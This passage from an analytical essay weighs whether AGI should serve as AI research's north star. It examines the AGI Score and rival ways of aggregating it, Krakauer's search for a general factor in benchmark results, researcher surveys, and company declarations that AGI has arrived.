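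Bennett also compares systems without weighting their tasks. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This avoids the hidden value judgement in a weighted score, but it often can't rank two systems because each can do a task that the other can't, such as trading shares or nursing patients.

His survey is useful because it shows that AGI research includes more than building bigger language models. He describes systems that combine search, logic and neural networks, and complains that scaling wastes data and energy. He thinks AGI will need a mixture of methods. People can therefore share the goal and still support a variety of approaches to it, though this does not show that the larger companies do rigorous work.

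Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that would suit Bennett's artificial scientist. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on one of his interviews, describes the test as giving an AI only the science known by 1901 and seeing whether it can derive what Einstein published in 1905. The test is admirably specific, and a system could clearly fail it.

According to 程, Hassabis has planned since DeepMind's founding to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. If AGI would speed up all other research, it could make sense to put it before other goals. That depends on how long AGI takes and what people give up while they wait, though DeepMind built AlphaFold without waiting for AGI.

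In December 2025, Hassabis argued with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, about whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder reported that Hassabis wrote that brains are "extremely general" and accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis thinks a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Even if he is right, he has shown only that general intelligence is possible, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not deny.

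### A different north star

LeCun and three co-authors, including Goldfeder and Wyder, set out the other side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They also want to replace AGI as the field's north star, but they do not cite the 2025 paper. They argue that human abilities only seem general because people do not notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the greatest chess player in history, but he is bad at chess compared with a computer.

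"Stop treating AGI as the north-star goal of AI research" rejects existing definitions of AGI. It argues that definitions covering every possible task are not feasible because a system with finite resources cannot do well at all of them, and it cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method works best for every problem. It accepts that definitions covering only human tasks are feasible, but calls them inconsistent because such tasks are not truly general. This second objection is mostly about the word "general" and does not show that a machine able to do most of what people can do would be impossible or useless.

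Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people cannot. The group would measure progress by how fast it learns. They think specialized AIs will usually outperform general ones, and that people should not rely on the same AI for tasks as different as protein folding and laundry.

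Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that research needs a variety of methods. They write that "homogeneity kills research" and worry that the field has concentrated on one kind of language model. But they want those methods to serve one goal, whereas Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want a variety of goals. SAI could easily fall into some of the same traps as AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined which tasks are useful and say that the choice is largely separate from their argument, but for Blili-Hamelin and colleagues it is the main thing to argue about.

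### General and specialised systems in 2026

Two results from 2026 seem to point in opposite directions on the value of generality. One concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem in which a computer must set many yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Many results in computer science assumed that the worst-case time for solving it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of a faster algorithm that refuted this assumption. Claude is a general language model, so the result seems to favor generality.

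The other is a purpose-built hurricane model that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in August 2026. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to the news agency AFP in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. Its performance appears to support the case for specialised models.

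These results show that a general model can make a major discovery in a technical field, and that a narrow one can be extremely useful without being a step towards AGI. They don't show which kind of system is the better investment, because the two worked on different problems with different resources. One brilliant proof also doesn't change a model's place on the grid of Morris and colleagues, which depends on how the model performs across most tasks.

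The 3-SAT result does not refute Goldfeder and colleagues either, because they allow that a general system can match a specialist if it develops specialised parts internally. They could explain Claude's success that way, so their claim is hard to test unless they say in advance what internal specialisation would look like. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) is less absolute. It favours groups of specialised systems but keeps AGI as a reference point for the range of abilities they should cover together.

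The hurricane model also complicates the argument about goals, because it came from DeepMind, which openly pursues AGI. DeepMind still did specific, useful work, though nobody knows how much more of it the company would have done without AGI as a goal. It is easier to study whether a general model can forecast hurricanes as well as a purpose-built one. Researchers could give both models the same data and computing budget, and compare their forecasts for the next hurricane season.

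## What measurements, surveys and the use of the term show

Defenders of AGI say researchers should repair the term by defining it better, and in October 2025, 33 authors tried to do so. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can at least match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its authors include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. People with very different views of current AI can therefore agree on a definition, at least when they choose to write one together.

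### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. They gave each ability 10 points, and a system with all 100 points counts as an AGI.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for maths and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems and 6 for hearing. It got 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving stored knowledge, 3 for speed, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

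A system can clearly fail this test, which answers much of the complaint that nobody says what would count against a claim about AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they do not score physical skills or specialised know-how that employers pay for, so GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean it could do 57% of jobs.

The 2025 assessment describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and anyone can assess a system by hand. This will make it harder for developers to train on the questions, but two careful testers could choose different questions and reach different scores. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the 2025 scores are a better guide to the method than to what the best models can do now.

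### Different totals from the same abilities

When testers add up points, a system's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory is not general, however good it is at maths. Fourati proposes a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here each *s* is the score for one ability, out of 100, and *p* controls how far strong scores can offset weak ones. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which is 57 for GPT-5. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, so its geometric mean is 0.

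The geometric mean is a poor measure of progress because a single zero makes the whole result zero. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to just 1 out of 100, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 39, while its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 57.1. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, rather than 0, because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were a thousand times smaller, the result would be roughly half as large.

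Fourati prefers to average the results for every *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5. To support this measure, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the second edition of Chollet's puzzle test, and that these scores are closer to 24 than to the ordinary average. This is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are different quantities and could easily be close by chance.

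Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects instead to the equal weights. "Equal weighting isn't neutral", Reynolds writes, because it assumes that every ability matters equally. Reynolds's illustrative weights include 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and maths, and 6% for speed. With these weights, GPT-5 would score about 64.

This result is odd because Reynolds complains that a system unable to retain anything new lacks something essential to intelligence, yet the new weights cut memory storage from 10% to 7%, which raises GPT-5's score. The weights depend heavily on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. An ability that nearly everyone has to some degree could correlate weakly with general intelligence in people and still be essential for an AI.

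| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, ordinary average | 27 | 57 |
| Reynolds' illustrative weights | 30 | 64 |
| Fourati's preferred measure | 7 | 24 |
| Geometric mean, with zeros left as zeros | 0 | 0 |

Some of the disagreement about formulas is factual. Reynolds suggests weakening one ability at a time and measuring how much the others get worse. If systems that cannot store memories also plan badly, that is a reason to give storage more weight. But storage is essential for an assistant used for a year and unnecessary for quick answers to unrelated questions. The designers of a score cannot determine by experiment which users' needs to put first, so the choice of formula is partly a value judgement, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would expect.

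The choice of formula matters less at the top of the scale, because a system with full marks for all ten abilities would score 100% with any of these. Geoffrey Irving defended AGI by saying that the vague borders of a destination matter only on arrival. With the AGI Score, the destination is fairly clear, but people disagree about how far away it is.

Other careful definitions differ on what counts as AGI. Google DeepMind's ten faculties include attention and social cognition, neither of which is among the ten abilities in the AGI Score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies several definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under the AGI Score or Chollet's definition. The economic definition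 gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, so others might judge some cases differently. Researchers clearly can define AGI, but a listener who hears only the word cannot tell which definition the speaker means.

### Is there a general ability to measure?

In the interview with Hendrix, Margaret Mitchell said that generality does not exist in itself and is only a product of many components. Psychologists study this question in people using mental tests. Those who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar factor in AI.

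Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so the main analysis covers 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks. These test general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. One factor explained 90% of the variation in these scores.

Newer models are better at nearly everything, which would produce a strong factor even if the abilities had little else in common. Krakauer therefore estimated how fast scores on each benchmark had risen, and measured how far each model was above or below that trend. One factor still explained 77% of the variation. A model that was especially good at maths for its date was usually good at programming and science too.

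The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length. Krakauer admits that four models are too few to establish a decline. Across all 22 models with scores on those benchmarks, the factor still explained 93%.

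Krakauer also looks for specialisation beneath the general factor. Once that factor is removed, the five benchmarks have an average correlation of −0.24 with one another. This is weak evidence of trade-offs because the negative average is mostly a result of the arithmetic. The factor weights the benchmarks almost equally, and subtracting something close to their common average pushes the remaining correlations towards an average of −0.25 whether or not any model has specialised. The pairs that are still positively correlated, competition maths with graduate science and school maths with programming, are more informative.

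Krakauer's results give defenders of AGI some support because they suggest that "general" can describe something measurable about AI models. But the general factor could come from similar training data as easily as from a shared ability, and none of the five benchmarks tests long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored 0. Krakauer's scale also compares models only with each other. It runs from 0 for Meta's Llama 2 to 100 for OpenAI's o1-preview, so a score of 100 does not mean human-level ability. Even if a general factor exists, AGI could still be a bad goal.

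### What researchers say they want

The most frequently cited survey on AGI as a goal comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society. It was answered by 475 people, about a fifth of them students (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Just over half were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe.

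Eryk Salvaggio, one of the paper's sixteen authors, wrote in Tech Policy Press that 77% of survey respondents prioritised AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile "over the direct pursuit of AGI". The other 23% chose AGI, according to an online summary by van der Weij. Salvaggio took the result as a sign that most experts would agree that AGI distracts from better-defined goals.

The question does not show that, because a researcher who wants AGI above all else, but wants it to be safe, could choose the first option, and so could one who thinks AGI is a meaningless term. The 77% therefore combines cautious supporters of AGI with its opponents, in unknown proportions. To test the paper's thesis, AAAI would have had to offer AGI alongside other goals that respondents considered equally safe.

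Other answers suggest that many respondents supported AI research, but cautiously. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, and 82% thought AGI developed by private companies should be under public control. Both views are compatible with keeping AGI as a goal.

It is also unclear how many people the 77% represents. AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the world). If the AGI questions were also optional, those who answered them may have had unusually strong views about AGI.

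The result is even a small problem for the paper, because if only 23% of respondents would put the direct pursuit of AGI first, AGI is not much of a north star for the rest. The authors could reply that a few companies control most of the computing power, and that a mostly academic sample is weak evidence of what those companies want. That is reasonable, but it would limit their argument to a few companies rather than AI research as a whole.

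In April 2025, Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which 51% of AI researchers said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed. That is a prediction, and someone can expect AGI without wanting it. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists which technical problems, if solved, would most reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. One can ask about research priorities in specific terms without mentioning AGI, as this survey did, though its question was about preventing harm and not about the best goals for the whole field.

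In the most relevant later survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly to find out whether technology companies' priorities match researchers' opinions. This is relevant to the trap of excluding people from decisions about goals. But even a wide gap between companies and researchers would not show that the goal of AGI had caused it, since companies in any industry may have different priorities from the scientists they rely on.

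### Who gets to say that AGI has arrived

People can change what they mean by AGI within a single conversation. Salvaggio cites an interview between the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. They began with a system that could do "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", but better. They then discussed "extraordinarily capable" systems, systems that could do almost any cognitive task, and finally systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. A government might need very different policies for the first kind of system and the last.

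OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial reason to define AGI more precisely. Their reported threshold of $100 billion in profits was specific, but it made AGI depend on prices and competition as well as on what a system could do. A model with $150 billion in annual revenue and $40 billion in running costs would qualify, with a profit of $110 billion. If a rival then forced the price down by a third, revenue would fall to $100 billion and profit to $60 billion, and the same model would no longer count as AGI.

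In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Such a declaration would also have fewer consequences, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run until 2032 and cover models built after AGI. But the companies did not publish a definition of AGI for the panel to apply, so the experts might have had to agree on one before they could judge whether OpenAI had reached it.

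In March 2025, Mitchell told Hendrix that organisations would declare AGI in the near future and try to make money from the claim, if only because they had already spent so much. Eighteen months later, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

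Mitchell was right about the declarations, but they do not prove that money was the reason for them. AI also improved enormously in those eighteen months, and observers with nothing to sell might have said the same. It is more telling that neither man's statement included a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. OpenAI's charter has a definition, and Brockman could have argued that Astra met it.

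The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, is made up of people who want to build AGI, so some of this criticism comes from people who share the goal. The society also says that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to ten tasks suggested by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

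Astra scored an impressive 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems, but only 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on one called AutomationBench. The society also warns against giving one system credit for another's work. OpenAI says that its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a more capable internal model, and that Astra formalised and verified the proof.

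A model's score on ARC-AGI-3, the latest edition of Chollet's test, can depend heavily on the software used to run the model. The system being tested explores unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim. Astra scored 62.7% with the software that ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses for every company's models. With software that let Astra keep its reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

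The higher score is probably the fairer comparison with people, who do not forget their plan after every move, while the standard setup makes it easier to compare companies' models. The gap between the two scores is larger than many that companies advertise between rival models, so a claim of AGI needs to state the test conditions as well as the test. Keeping a plan during a game is easier than remembering something learned last month, so the 99.9% does not show that Astra has overcome GPT-5's worst weakness on the AGI Score.

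ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect result does not prove AGI. By Chollet's standard, whether Astra qualifies depends on whether anyone can design a fourth edition that people find easy and Astra fails.

The declarations are strong evidence that influential people use the term without saying what they mean, but not that the term makes research worse, because Huang and Brockman were speaking to the public rather than designing experiments. They also make it possible to test how much AGI guides research. If it is a north star, researchers who believe they have reached it should need a new goal. Someone could compare the projects OpenAI's researchers began in the year before September 2026 with those they begin in the year after, and do the same for a laboratory whose leaders made no such declaration. If OpenAI's projects change no more than the other laboratory's, the term was probably not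 guiding much of the work, and dropping it would do little to improve that work.
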